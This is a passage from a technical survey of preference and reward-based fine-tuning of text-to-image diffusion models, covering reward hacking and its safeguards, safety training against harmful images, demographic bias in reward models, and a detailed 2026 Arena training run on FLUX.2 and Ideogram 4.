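The correction prevented nearly all of the loss in three of the four cases, and human judges also preferred its images in a study of 100 pairs per task. Part of the benefit may come from the learning rate, which on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was a third of the original's. On GenEval with that model, the correction does not replace a penalty. It left ImageReward at 0.87, below the untrained model's 1.06, whereas Liu and colleagues' penalised run ended above its starting point.

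With PickScore as the reward, the original method raised the quality score to 1.16 but drew distorted bodies and nearly identical faces across seeds. In the published examples, GRPO-Guard kept the faces varied and the bodies realistic. Wang, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that better clipping can't correct errors in the reward model.

They also found that the step weighting from TempFlow-GRPO sped up learning but made quality decline much earlier. A faster method therefore needs more frequent checks.

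### What each safeguard costs

| Safeguard | Main cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | passes through the reference model, and slower learning | occasional hacking on some prompts |
| Early stopping | whatever later training would have gained | damage before the stop |
| Several rewards | running every scorer and tuning the weights | faults that no scorer detects |
| Updated reference | a copy of recent weights and a rule for updating it | gradual drift from the original |

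In Flow-GRPO, the extra passes for the KL penalty take up to a quarter of the training compute. The penalty also slows learning, which can add more compute than the passes do. When He, Ye and colleagues trained a model to draw one to nine objects, its counting accuracy after 2,000 steps was 77 per cent without a penalty, 56 per cent with a penalty weight of 0.01 and 41 per cent with a weight of 0.04.

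Early stopping needs no change to the training code, but someone has to notice when quality declines. In the GRPO-Guard study, quality began to fall around the middle of the run, while text accuracy was still improving. Ba and colleagues had GPT-4o check sample images at fixed intervals, drop any reward that was causing collapse and return to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o's assessments matched those of human experts on 90.5 per cent of 200 samples, and the checks added 0.4 per cent to the cost of training.

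Adding rewards slows progress on the main one. He, Ye and colleagues combined rewards for spelling, aesthetics and ImageReward, weighted 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Spelling improved much more slowly than with GARDO, which uses the aesthetics and ImageReward scorers only to decide where to apply the penalty. The weights are also hard to tune. Ba and colleagues tried four mixtures of four rewards, and the share of images that improved on all four stayed between 12.4 and 13.4 per cent, slightly below the 13.7 per cent from the best single reward. A more targeted option is to penalise exploits that developers have already seen, as in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*.

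Updating the reference speeds up training but gives up some protection against reward hacking. GARDO without its diversity term combines an updated reference with a selective penalty, and its final HPSv3 score was between those of the unpenalised and fully penalised runs. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. The risk is clearer in Kang and colleagues' work with preference pairs, where images degraded badly when nothing limited the updates to the reference.

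For a first run, a KL penalty with a fixed reference model is the safest choice because it protects quality and variety and needs no extra scorer. If learning is too slow, the first thing to try is lowering the penalty's weight.

### Symptoms and likely causes

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds grid patterns and huge lettering to the faults already described. The causes below are the most likely, and several can act together.

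| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Oversaturated colours | a preference or aesthetic score that favours vivid images | compare average saturation with the original model's; ask judges about realism separately |
| One recurring style or type of face | a scorer's bias, with a weak penalty or none | view unrelated prompts side by side |
| Nearly the same image from every seed | no KL penalty, or too long a run | measure distances between images for one prompt, starting from the same noise as the original model |
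| Garbled text | a reward that doesn't cover spelling | run a text reader on sign prompts before and after training |
| Huge lettering that crowds out the scene | a reward for spelling alone | use prompts that also describe a setting, and check the setting |
| Blank backgrounds with isolated objects | a reward from an object detector | test ordinary prompts with a preference score that played no part in training |
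| Extra limbs or fused objects | scorers that miss structural faults | inspect images at full size; use a detector such as ArtifactReward |
| Stripes, grids or leftover noise | too much training without a working limit on updates | track DeQA across checkpoints; check how often clipping takes effect |

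## Using preference training to reduce harmful images

Reducing sexual, violent or demeaning images requires preference pairs or rewards that directly address harm. Training for general appeal isn't enough by itself, because the loss still favours one image when both in a pair are explicit, and a beauty score doesn't necessarily fall when a picture is violent.

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested five open models, including community versions that bypass content restrictions, with prompts meant to elicit harmful images. Human evaluators looked at 1,500 images and found harmful content in 89.2 per cent of those from gore prompts, 47.6 per cent of those from sexual prompts and 43.6 per cent of those from prompts about stereotypes.

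### The effect of ordinary preference training

The available measurements suggest that ordinary preference training makes harmful images slightly more common. Pick-a-Pic contains explicit prompts because it records what users typed. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), the paper behind Diffusion-KTO, ran an automatic checker on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 before and after training on that dataset. These are the shares it flagged as unsafe:

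| Test prompts | Original | Diffusion-DPO | Diffusion-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 4.4% | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| HPSv2 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

All four changes go in the same direction, but they are small. If each model generated 2,500 images, as in the paper's other Pick-a-Pic results, the rise from 4.4 to 5.8 per cent has a margin of error of at least 1.2 points. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) suggests removing harmful content from the preference data before training.

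Reward models can have a much stronger effect. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of three fast image generators and used the gradient of each reward model to adjust the starting noise. The prompts were plain, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". With PickScore as the reward, the share of images that a classifier rated as unsafe to any degree rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Fine-tuning might have a smaller effect, because the same weights are used for every prompt and a KL penalty can limit how much the model changes. But reward-gradient training uses the same kind of gradient, so a run that uses PickScore should include a check for a rise in unsafe images.

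### Safe and unsafe images as a pair

*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the Diffusion-DPO loss to reduce harmful images. The method, first called SafetyDPO, starts from 723 harmful concepts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. A language model wrote prompts describing harmful scenes, then rewrote each one to remove the harmful element while changing as little else as possible. The image model being aligned generated an image from each version. This produced 15,690 image pairs for training and 8,000 for testing.

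Each pair enters the loss twice. If $p^U$ and $p^S$ are the unsafe and safe prompts, and $x^U$ and $x^S$ their images, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(x^S \succ x^U \mid p^U) + L_{\text{DPO}}(x^S \succ x^U \mid p^S).$$

The first term trains the model to respond to a harmful prompt with the safe image. Used alone, it would also train the model to ignore parts of its prompts, so the second term makes the safe image the preferred one for the prompt it fits. Without the second term, the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 32.3 to 30.8, and the share of images flagged as harmful rose from 7 to 16 per cent.

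The winning image in each training pair has to resemble the losing one. When Liu and colleagues used a plain black image as the winner, which is the nearest equivalent of a refusal, the share of images flagged rose to 21 per cent and FID worsened from 71.0 to 85.4. When the winner is a safe image similar to the loser, the trained model usually keeps the layout and drops the harmful element.

The prompt determines which image loses, so nobody had to label the images. This also makes the labels noisy. Classifiers flagged only 43 per cent of the images made from the dataset's unsafe prompts, so many of the losing images may show nothing harmful.

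### Seven adapters merged into one

Whether an image is harmful depends on context, such as whether a knife appears in a kitchen or in an assault. Liu and colleagues found that training worked less well as the number of concepts grew, so they trained a separate rank-4 LoRA adapter for each of seven categories. Each adapter took about 2 hours on one GPU for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 18 hours for SDXL, or about 14 and 126 GPU-hours in total.

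To merge the adapters, the researchers ran 100 unsafe prompts through the model with each adapter in turn. For every neuron, they counted how often each adapter gave the strongest response, and copied that neuron's weights from the adapter with the highest count. The merged adapter is no larger than a single original adapter.

On the test prompts, the merged adapter reduced the share of images flagged as harmful from 51 to 7 per cent. A single adapter trained on all the categories left 16 to 22 per cent flagged, depending on the category. The adapter trained only on hate left an average of 14 per cent, so the categories evidently overlap. The merged adapter draws on seven training runs, and some of its advantage may come from the extra training.

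| Model | Flagged, own test prompts | Flagged, I2P | Flagged, Unsafe Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51% | 36% | 52% | 69.8 | 33.5 |
| with ESD-u | 22% | 25% | 21% | 73.0 | 29.6 |
| with AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 16% | 71.0 | 32.3 |
| SDXL | 49% | 31% | 47% | 68.9 | 35.6 |
| with AlignGuard | 9% | 8% | 11% | 75.2 | 34.7 |

People wrote the prompts in I2P and Unsafe Diffusion, so the gains extend beyond the style of the machine-written training prompts. AlignGuard also produced fewer harmful images from prompts disguised to look harmless, with 7 to 12 per cent flagged, compared with 43 to 67 per cent for the original model. ESD-u, which removes concepts from the weights, collapsed when given all 723 concepts, so Liu and colleagues gave it only the seven category names. This makes the comparison uneven, but it also shows the advantage of training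 on pairs when the list of harms is long.

The evidence that more data helps is weak. After training on a tenth of the pairs, 10 per cent of images were flagged, compared with 17 per cent after training on half the pairs and 7 per cent after training on all of them.

Later work changes parts of this method. *SafeCtrl* (2025) uses preference pairs to train a separate module that suppresses only the unsafe region of an image, because updating the whole model can also alter safe regions. *DETONATE* (Prasad, Borah and colleagues, 2025) modifies the DPO loss and tests it on SDXL with hateful prompts about race, gender and disability. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) varies the limits on harmful content by user, whereas AlignGuard applies the same limits to everyone.

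### Reinforcement learning with a safety reward

An ordinary reward backfires on harmful prompts, because an image that shows the harm also matches the prompt. Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, avoid this by changing the prompt's embedding before computing the reward. They embed a set of safe descriptions and a set of unsafe ones with HPSv2's text encoder, and take the normalised difference between the two averages as a safety direction $v$. If a prompt's embedding $z$ points away from $v$, they replace it with

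$$z' = \frac{z+0.5\,v}{\|z+0.5\,v\|}$$

and score the image by its similarity to $z'$. Other prompts keep their usual reward. GRPO then trains Stable Diffusion 1.4 with this reward, which needs no separately trained harm classifier.

The training set had about 1,900 prompts on nudity and 7,100 on ordinary objects, counts and positions. Although nudity was the only category of harm in the training prompts, the share of images flagged as inappropriate on I2P fell from 48.9 to 18.1 per cent across seven categories. AlignGuard's hate adapter also reduced harm in categories other than hate. These results are fairly good evidence that safety training generalises across kinds of harm.

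A detector found 31 exposed body parts, down from 646. A second version, trained only against unsafe descriptions, reduced the count to 15 but left 33.4 per cent of images flagged. The paper's abstract combines the first version's 18.1 per cent with the second version's 15 detections, although no single model achieved both.

The effect on ordinary prompts is unclear. The GenEval score rose from 42.1 to 47.8 per cent, but many training prompts resembled that benchmark, and training on nudity prompts alone raised the score only to 44.1. FID worsened from 37.4 to 52.3. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to training on generated images, which differ from the photographs used to compute FID. Their explanation is plausible, but only a human comparison on ordinary prompts could show whether the images got worse.

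Kumar and colleagues also tested AlignGuard and got weaker results than its own paper reports. Stable Diffusion 2.1 with AlignGuard produced 425 detections. Excluding feet, bellies and armpits, the count is 136, compared with 304 for the original version 1.4. They give AlignGuard an overall harm rate of 19.8 per cent, but this can't be a proper average because it is lower than all five category rates they list for it, so it shouldn't be used to rank the two methods.

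### Other safeguards and their cost

| Safeguard | What it covers | Cost on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | harm that the filter recognises, before the model learns it | gaps where the filter removed harmless images |
| Checking prompts | requests whose wording reveals the harm | wrongly refused requests |
| Checking finished images | visible harm, whatever the prompt | wrongly blocked images |
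| Removing concepts from the weights | usually a short list of named concepts | often less accurate images |
| Safety preference training | many kinds of harm, even when the wording looks harmless | some change to every image |

Filtering the training data requires a new pretraining run, and large web collections still contain unsafe images after filtering. Checks on prompts and finished images leave the model unchanged, so they don't reduce the quality of the images they allow. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) intervene during image generation. They train a small network that monitors the denoising process and steers a frozen model away from harmful content as it emerges.

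Clark and colleagues consider such measures complementary to fine-tuning. In one of their experiments, the prompt was "swimsuit", which is harmless and would pass a prompt check, but Stable Diffusion mostly generated people wearing swimsuits. After training with gradients from a classifier for explicit images, it generated swimsuits laid flat. The trained model would be less useful to someone who wanted an ordinary beach photograph.

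Common quality measures can miss such costs. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with TIFA, which asks a vision-language model detailed questions about whether the image matches the prompt. The second column gives the average share of unsafe or adversarial prompts that still produced explicit images:

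| Method | Explicit images | TIFA | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.6% | 76.3 | 17.2 |
| SLD, guidance away from harm | 59.8% | 73.9 | 21.9 |
| RECE, concept removal | 18.1% | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| MACE, concept removal | 7.4% | 62.6 | 24.9 |
| DES, text-encoder training | 1.0% | 71.6 | 16.2 |
| SAGE, text-encoder training | 1.2% | 75.4 | 15.9 |

DES improved FID but made images less faithful to their prompts. On food prompts, its TIFA score fell from 84.1 to 71.1, probably because safety training pushed the text encoder's vectors closer together and so gave the denoiser less distinct inputs. Yousaf and colleagues propose SAGE, which penalizes this shrinkage and preserves the similarities between related prompts.

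AlignGuard bases its claim to preserve quality on FID and CLIP scores, the two measures that did not detect the damage in DES. Anyone who adopts it should also run GenEval or TIFA before and after training.

### The limit set by open weights

Anyone with a model's weights can choose which adapters to load and which checks to run, and can train the model further. Liu and colleagues point out that merging a safety adapter into the weights before release makes it harder to remove. But *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) found that even ordinary fine-tuning can bring back suppressed content.

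A developer who publishes weights can therefore set a safer default but can't enforce it. A company that runs the model as a service keeps control and can combine safety training with checks on prompts and images. The original weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL are already public, so later safety training mainly helps people who want to avoid harmful images and businesses that build products on these models. They should repeat the safety tests after any further fine-tuning, including preference training meant only to improve how images look.

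### Demographic bias

Pretrained models already have a strong demographic skew. Li, Singh and Grover (2024), in *PopAlign*, found 6 women among 100 images for the prompt "doctor" and none among 100 for "engineer".

Reward models can add to this. In another experiment with frozen weights, Abdel Magid and colleagues searched for starting noise that produced, for example, an Asian female doctor from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor. They then adjusted the noise to raise the reward. With HPS, 89.2 per cent of images that had shown a non-White person changed to show a White one. The figure was 76.1 per cent with ImageReward and 36.2 per cent with CLIP.

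These percentages probably overstate the bias of the scores. The starting points were unusual for the generators, so almost any change might have moved the images toward the usual output. A CLIP network also assigned the racial categories. But when the researchers lowered the reward instead of raising it, non-White subjects mostly stayed non-White, which suggests the scores were partly responsible. In a separate test on matched pictures of people, HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest".

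A reward model can avoid one bias and still have another. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* found that attractiveness affected ImageReward comparatively little, possibly because its annotators' instructions put less weight on personal taste. There is less direct evidence about bias in fine-tuned models. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traces gender and ethnic bias from preference datasets through image reward models to video models trained with them.

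### Correcting bias with groups of images

A pair of single images can't express a preference for balance, because nothing is wrong with one picture of a male doctor. PopAlign therefore compares sets. The losing set comes from a neutral prompt such as "doctor", and the winning set from versions of the prompt that specify different genders and races. Training treats each image separately, with the loss

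$$L=-\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\left(\gamma\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}-\mu\right]\right),$$

where $c$ is the neutral prompt, $\gamma$ is 1 for the winning set and −1 for the losing set, and $\mu$ is the batch average of the log-ratio. Suppose each set has 100 images of doctors, with 50 women in the winning set and 6 in the losing set. Training then raises the likelihood of 50 images of women and lowers that of 6, while for men it raises 50 and lowers 94. The net effect is a shift toward women.

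On SDXL, this reduced the measured gender discrepancy by 0.233 and the race discrepancy by 0.408, with comparable image quality. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) also compares groups of images and applies the idea to Stable Diffusion 1.5.

*HoloFair* (2026) brings the same aim to GRPO, which already generates a group of images for each prompt. A classifier sorts the $N$ images into categories, and an image in category $k$, which contains $N_k$ images, receives the reward

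$$r_k=\log\frac{N-N_k+\epsilon}{N_k+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With 20 men and 4 women, each image of a man earns about −1.6 and each image of a woman about 1.6. In an evenly split group, every image earns zero.

GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation, which would exaggerate small imbalances here too. In a group with 13 images of men and 11 of women, each image of a woman would still have an advantage of about 1.1. The developer also has to choose the target, which need not be an equal split.

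## A complete training run from 2026

Arena runs a website where visitors type a prompt, see images from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The company turns the votes into a score for each model, similar to a chess rating. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64 per cent of the votes between them. In October 2026, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* described how Arena's researchers used such votes to improve two strong open models, FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4.

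### How the models differ from Stable Diffusion 3.5

All three models are flow-matching transformers that work on latents, but the newer two encode prompts with much larger language models and handle guidance differently.

| | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | FLUX.2 [dev] | Ideogram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | 8.1 billion parameters | 32 billion | 9.3 billion |
| Text encoder | two CLIP networks and T5 | a 24-billion-parameter Mistral vision-language model | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion |
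| Guidance | two passes through one network | one pass | two separate networks |
| Prompt format | ordinary text | ordinary text | a structured caption in JSON |

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the model's page on Hugging Face, mentions guidance distillation, which trains a network to reproduce the guided prediction in a single pass. Hugging Face's *Ideogram 4* explains that Ideogram 4 has a second transformer for the prediction without a prompt, so an adapter on the main transformer leaves that part of the guidance formula unchanged.

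The newer models also start from a higher level. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena*, a copy of the leaderboard from early 2026, lists Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large at 939, nearly 200 points below Arena's figure for FLUX.2 [dev]. With that gap, voters would prefer FLUX.2 about three times in four.

Most of the procedure would still work on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The training method is DiffusionNFT, which Zheng and colleagues developed on the Medium version with the same number of images per round, resolution and number of sampling steps. The rewards are calculated from only the prompt and the finished image, so they work with any generator. The finished adapters would not work on Stable Diffusion 3.5, because the networks differ and Black Forest Labs trained a new latent space for FLUX.2 from scratch, according to its announcement *FLUX.2* (2025).

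### Filtering the prompts

The Arena team started from prompts that users had typed on the site. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, to filter out requests to edit an existing image, very short prompts, prompts that depended on obscure names, and anything not in fluent English. The team kept 10,000 prompts for training and 1,000 for validation. After analysing more than 4 million prompts, Arena had already reported that vague or malformed ones can distort its rankings.

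In an early test, a model trained on 100,000 unfiltered prompts scored 3.6 percentage points lower than one trained on the filtered 10,000. A run uses 48 prompts per round for 150 rounds, or at most 7,200 in total, so the larger set's size had little chance to help. The validation prompts passed through the same filter, so the results provide little evidence about performance on one-line prompts or prompts in other languages.

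### A reward model from 5 million votes

The preference reward comes from the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B. The team added a single layer that turns its internal state into a score, then trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on about 5 million votes cast between April 2025 and June 2026. They removed careless voters first. During training they also varied each image's brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5 per cent and added faint noise, a simple precaution against a reward that depends on such surface properties and favours oversaturated images.

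To see how much the number of votes mattered, the team saved the reward model at several points in its training and used each version for a separate run on FLUX.2:

| Votes seen | Approximate updates to the reward model | Win rate over the original FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | 500 | 61.1% |
| about 5.6 million | 5,500 | 64.2% |

The paper presents this as a scaling law for preference data, but the experiment can't separate the effect of more votes from the effect of longer training. The reward model was trained on each vote only once, in batches of about 1,024, so the version trained on 10,000 votes had received only ten updates. Several passes over the same votes might have produced a much better reward model. Even if the gain came entirely from adding votes, most of it had arrived by 100,000 votes.

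### Checklists for requested and unrequested content

Preference scores detect missing objects poorly, so the second reward uses a checklist from *Arena-T2I Hard*. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions before training, about 18 per prompt on average. During training, an ordinary copy of Qwen3.6-27B answers them for each image, and the reward is the share of questions it answers "yes".

This reward has an obvious loophole, because it never penalises adding things to the picture. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A model trained on preference and the first checklist also put a solid toy horse on the table, which makes the toys easier to recognise but contradicts the prompt.

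The team therefore added a third reward, a checklist for unwanted content. Its questions cover explicit prohibitions, the background, the requested style, and whether the image is free of prominent things the prompt didn't mention.

Many users want the model to fill in the scene, so penalising every addition would be a mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore labelled each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and the third reward applies only to the 3,140 strict ones. "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" is open. Two of the paper's authors also labelled 400 prompts, and for 89.5 per cent of them they agreed with Gemini on whether the prompt was strict. They disagreed with 20 of Gemini's 120 strict labels, so the reward also penalised additions to some prompts that left room for them.

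### Cancelling the reward for an exploit

The first stage of the run used these three rewards. The team then examined 205 failures of the resulting model and found two recurring faults. The model added unrequested, garbled text to images, and it drifted toward photorealism when the prompt named another style, such as a storybook illustration.

For the second stage, they trained another adapter with a detector for each fault. The text detector queries Qwen3.6-27B with one question about the image. The style detector uses the same model to compare the new image with one from the original FLUX.2 for the same prompt, side by side and in both orders, and pick the more photographic one. The comparison helps because it's hard to judge from one image how much realism is too much. They use this detector only when the prompt specifies a style other than photography.

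When a detector finds the fault it checks for, the program sets any positive preference score to zero. The team gave no bonus to images without the fault, because the model could then earn reward by learning to satisfy the detector.

### One image through the formula

The three rewards have different scales, so the program first converts each one to $z$, the number of standard deviations it lies above that reward's mean across all images in the round.

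Take an invented example. The prompt is "flat cartoon of a red fox on a plain white background, nothing else", and one of its 24 images shows a handsome, nearly photographic fox beside some flowers. All the numbers below are made up:

| Reward | Raw value | Mean in the round | Standard deviation | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Requested content | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
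| Unrequested content | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.25 | −0.8 |

The prompt is strict, so all three rewards count, each with a weight of 1. In the first stage, which has no detectors, the total is

$$R = 1.5+0.5-0.8 = 1.2.$$

In the second stage, the style detector finds the photographic look and cancels the 1.5, which leaves $R = -0.3$. The program then compares the image with the others for the same prompt and converts the result into the weight $r$ that DiffusionNFT uses:

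$$A = \frac{R-\text{group mean}}{\text{standard deviation of } R \text{ in the round}},\qquad r = \frac12+\frac{A}{10}, \quad\text{limited to the range 0 to 1.}$$

Suppose the group mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 1.25 in both stages. Without the veto, $A$ is 0.8 and $r$ is 0.58, so training pulls the model toward this image. With the veto, $A$ is −0.4 and $r$ is 0.46, so training pushes the model away. Dividing by 10 keeps both effects small, since an image has to score one standard deviation above its group's mean for $r$ to reach 0.6.

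If the prompt had been neutral or open, the −0.8 would have dropped out, and the first-stage total would have been 2.0.

The veto can miss flawed images because it removes only scores above the average of the whole round, while the final comparison is within one prompt. Suppose a difficult prompt produces preference scores around −1.0, and one image with garbled text gets −0.2. The veto doesn't remove that score because it's below the round's average of 0, and the image still scores higher than the rest of its group. Normalising the preference reward within each prompt would fix this.

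### The configuration

Both runs froze the original weights and trained LoRA adapters on the transformer only. Each round generated 24 images at 512 by 512 pixels for each of 48 prompts, using 10 steps of the deterministic sampler, and made one update. There were 150 rounds, which the paper calls epochs.

| | FLUX.2 [dev] | Ideogram 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter rank and $\alpha$ | 64 and 128 | 32 and 64 |
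| Precision of the frozen weights | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Guidance weight | 4 | 7 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.00015 |
| KL penalty weight | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Images per GPU at a time | 3 | 3 |
| Accumulation steps | 12 | 6 |
| GPUs | 32 | 64 |

Each batch contains 1,152 images, whether calculated from the prompts ($48\times24$) or from the hardware ($3\times12\times32$ for FLUX.2 and $3\times6\times64$ for Ideogram 4). A full run therefore generates 172,800 images but updates the weights only 150 times.

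FLUX.2's frozen denoiser alone takes 64 GB in 16 bits, compared with 9.3 GB for Ideogram 4 in 8 bits. The reward model and the checklist judge would each need another 54 GB in 16 bits, so they are better placed on their own GPUs. The judge also answers up to about 21,000 questions about requested content in every round.

Ideogram 4 needed one more reward because training damaged its ability to render text in images. A vision-language model transcribes the text in each image without seeing the prompt. An exact match with the requested words counts for 50 per cent of the reward, similarity to the requested words for 30 per cent, and the share of those words that appear anywhere in the transcription for 20 per cent.

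Black Forest Labs fine-tuned FLUX.2 several times before release to suppress abusive images, so a run like this one should end with new safety tests.

### Averaging two adapters

The models from the first two stages won about equally often against the original FLUX.2, but on different prompts. The first clearly lost on 204 of the 1,000 validation prompts and the second on 234, with only 92 in common. The third stage averages the two adapters, which requires no training:

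$$\Delta W = \tfrac12 B_1A_1+\tfrac12 B_2A_2$$

To get the exact average, the team stacked the two $A$ matrices and placed the halved $B$ matrices side by side, which makes one adapter of rank 128. Averaging the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately is cruder, because the product then includes the mixed terms $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$. The team used this method for the models trained with PickScore, and it worked too.

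### Win rates over the original FLUX.2

Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each trained model with the original on the validation prompts. It saw every pair twice, in both orders, and followed judging instructions that Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues published in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2025). The team then repeated the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| Training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
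| Earlier multi-reward recipe | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Requested content only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Stage 1: unrequested content added | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| Stage 2: detectors added | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Stage 3: average of the two adapters | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The first row shows the risk of reusing settings from another model. The run used the recipe that Zheng and colleagues released with DiffusionNFT, which combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP scores with GenEval and text rewards. A mixture of those rewards had worked well on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but the FLUX.2 model trained with this recipe lost seven in ten comparisons.

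Training on preference alone produced no overall improvement. The images stayed attractive, but they left out more and more of what the prompts asked for as training went on.

Each Gemini figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. This covers the choice of prompts but not the randomness of training, because the team ran each recipe with only one random seed. They also reported the best of five checkpoints, chosen on the same 1,000 prompts. If all five were equally good and their errors independent, picking the highest would add about 1.5 points. The real effect is probably smaller because checkpoints from one run resemble each other, and most rows benefit similarly. This selection doesn't undermine the large differences in the table, but the step from 64.2 to 66.0 per cent isn't convincing by itself.

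A test on 791 prompts from *Multimodal RewardBench 2* avoids the selection problem, because the team hadn't used them for training or choosing checkpoints. Stage 1 won 56.3 per cent of comparisons and stage 3 won 60.1 per cent, so averaging helped there as well. The reward for avoiding unrequested content looks less useful on these prompts. Without it, stage 1's win rate was only 0.7 points lower, at 55.6 per cent, compared with a gap of 5.3 points on Arena's own prompts. The team suggests that the outside prompts are simpler and leave fewer constraints to break.

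I trust the GPT-5.4 column more than the Gemini one. Gemini models filtered the prompts, wrote the checklists, classified prompts as strict or not, and expanded the test prompts before generation, so a Gemini judge is likely to apply similar standards to the images. The two judges also disagree about which reward model is better. When PickScore replaces Arena's reward model, the stage 1 win rate falls from 64.2 to 58.1 per cent with the Gemini judge but rises from 56.1 to 61.1 per cent with GPT-5.4. It is therefore unclear whether Arena's 5 million private votes produced a better training signal than PickScore, a public scorer from 2023.

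### Which design choices mattered

The team also changed one part of the design at a time. The first two columns show Gemini's verdicts on the validation prompts:

| Change | Arena's reward model | PickScore | Outside prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested content: penalised on all prompts → only strict ones | 60.5% → 64.2% | 52.0% → 58.1% | 49.9% → 56.3% |
| Detectors: used on all prompts → only where they apply | 55.9% → 63.5% | 57.0% → 57.1% | – |
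| Detectors: bonus for passing → veto | 52.6% → 63.5% | 41.9% → 57.1% | 46.7% → 56.3% |
| Averaging: two checkpoints of one run → two recipes | 64.4% → 66.0% | 56.1% → 62.6% | 55.9% → 60.1% |

The evidence is strongest for using a veto instead of a bonus, with gains of 10 to 15 points in every column. Restricting the penalty to strict prompts also helped each time. On the outside prompts, the unrestricted penalty did worse than no penalty.

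However, adding the detectors did not raise the win rate above stage 1. It changed which comparisons the model won, with more wins for clean text and for following the prompt, so the averaging had different strengths to combine. There was no control that averaged two stage 1 runs with different seeds, so some of the gain in the last row could come from averaging any two separate runs.

Ideogram 4 was harder to improve. With Gemini as the judge, training on the preference reward alone lowered its win rate against the original model to 26.6 per cent, while training on all the stage 1 rewards together raised it to 55.3 per cent. The judges disagreed on whether the version trained without the penalty for unrequested content improved on the original. Gemini preferred it in 40.1 per cent of comparisons and GPT-5.4 in 57.9 per cent. The team saw no obvious exploits in the stage 1 model and stopped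 after that stage.

### Scores from live voters

The final test put the trained models on Arena's site, where voters compared them blind with other models:

| Model | Original | Stage 1 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 1132.8 ± 14 | 1190.3 | 1202.1 ± 13 |
| Ideogram 4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1223.5 ± 13 | – |

FLUX.2's gain of 69 points corresponds to winning about 60 per cent of votes against the original, between the two automatic judges' estimates. The gain has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the improvement is real, but the extra 12 points from averaging could be noise. The starting score is also somewhat uncertain. CodeSOTA's *Arena · Text-to-Image*, a copy of the leaderboard from spring 2026, lists FLUX.2 [dev] at 1150, which would reduce the gain to 52 points, though scores shift as new models join.

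Ideogram 4 gained 19.5 points, with a margin of error of about 14, which means voters would prefer the trained version about 53 per cent of the time. The gain moved it past every open model on the leaderboard of 4 September, but it remained below the best closed models. OpenAI's leading model scored 1384 in the table Arena (2026) published on 3 June.

These results are the strongest evidence in the paper because people voted without knowing which model had made which image. However, Arena tested its own models on its own leaderboard. Blind voting leaves little room for favouritism, but the models had an advantage over others because they learned from prompts by the site's users and, with Arena's reward model, from those users' votes. Some of the gain may therefore reflect a better fit to these users and not appear with other audiences. Arena publishes its leaderboard history as a dataset,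 so outsiders can check the scores, though not how the models would do with other voters.

Others can at least repeat the training. The team is releasing 1,000 of its prompts. After training with those and the public PickScore, the averaged FLUX.2 model beat the original in 61.5 per cent of comparisons judged by Gemini and 60.4 per cent of those judged by GPT-5.4. With all 10,000 prompts, the figures were 62.6 and 62.3 per cent. Someone without 32 large GPUs could try the same rewards on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but should look for that model's own faults before writing detectors.
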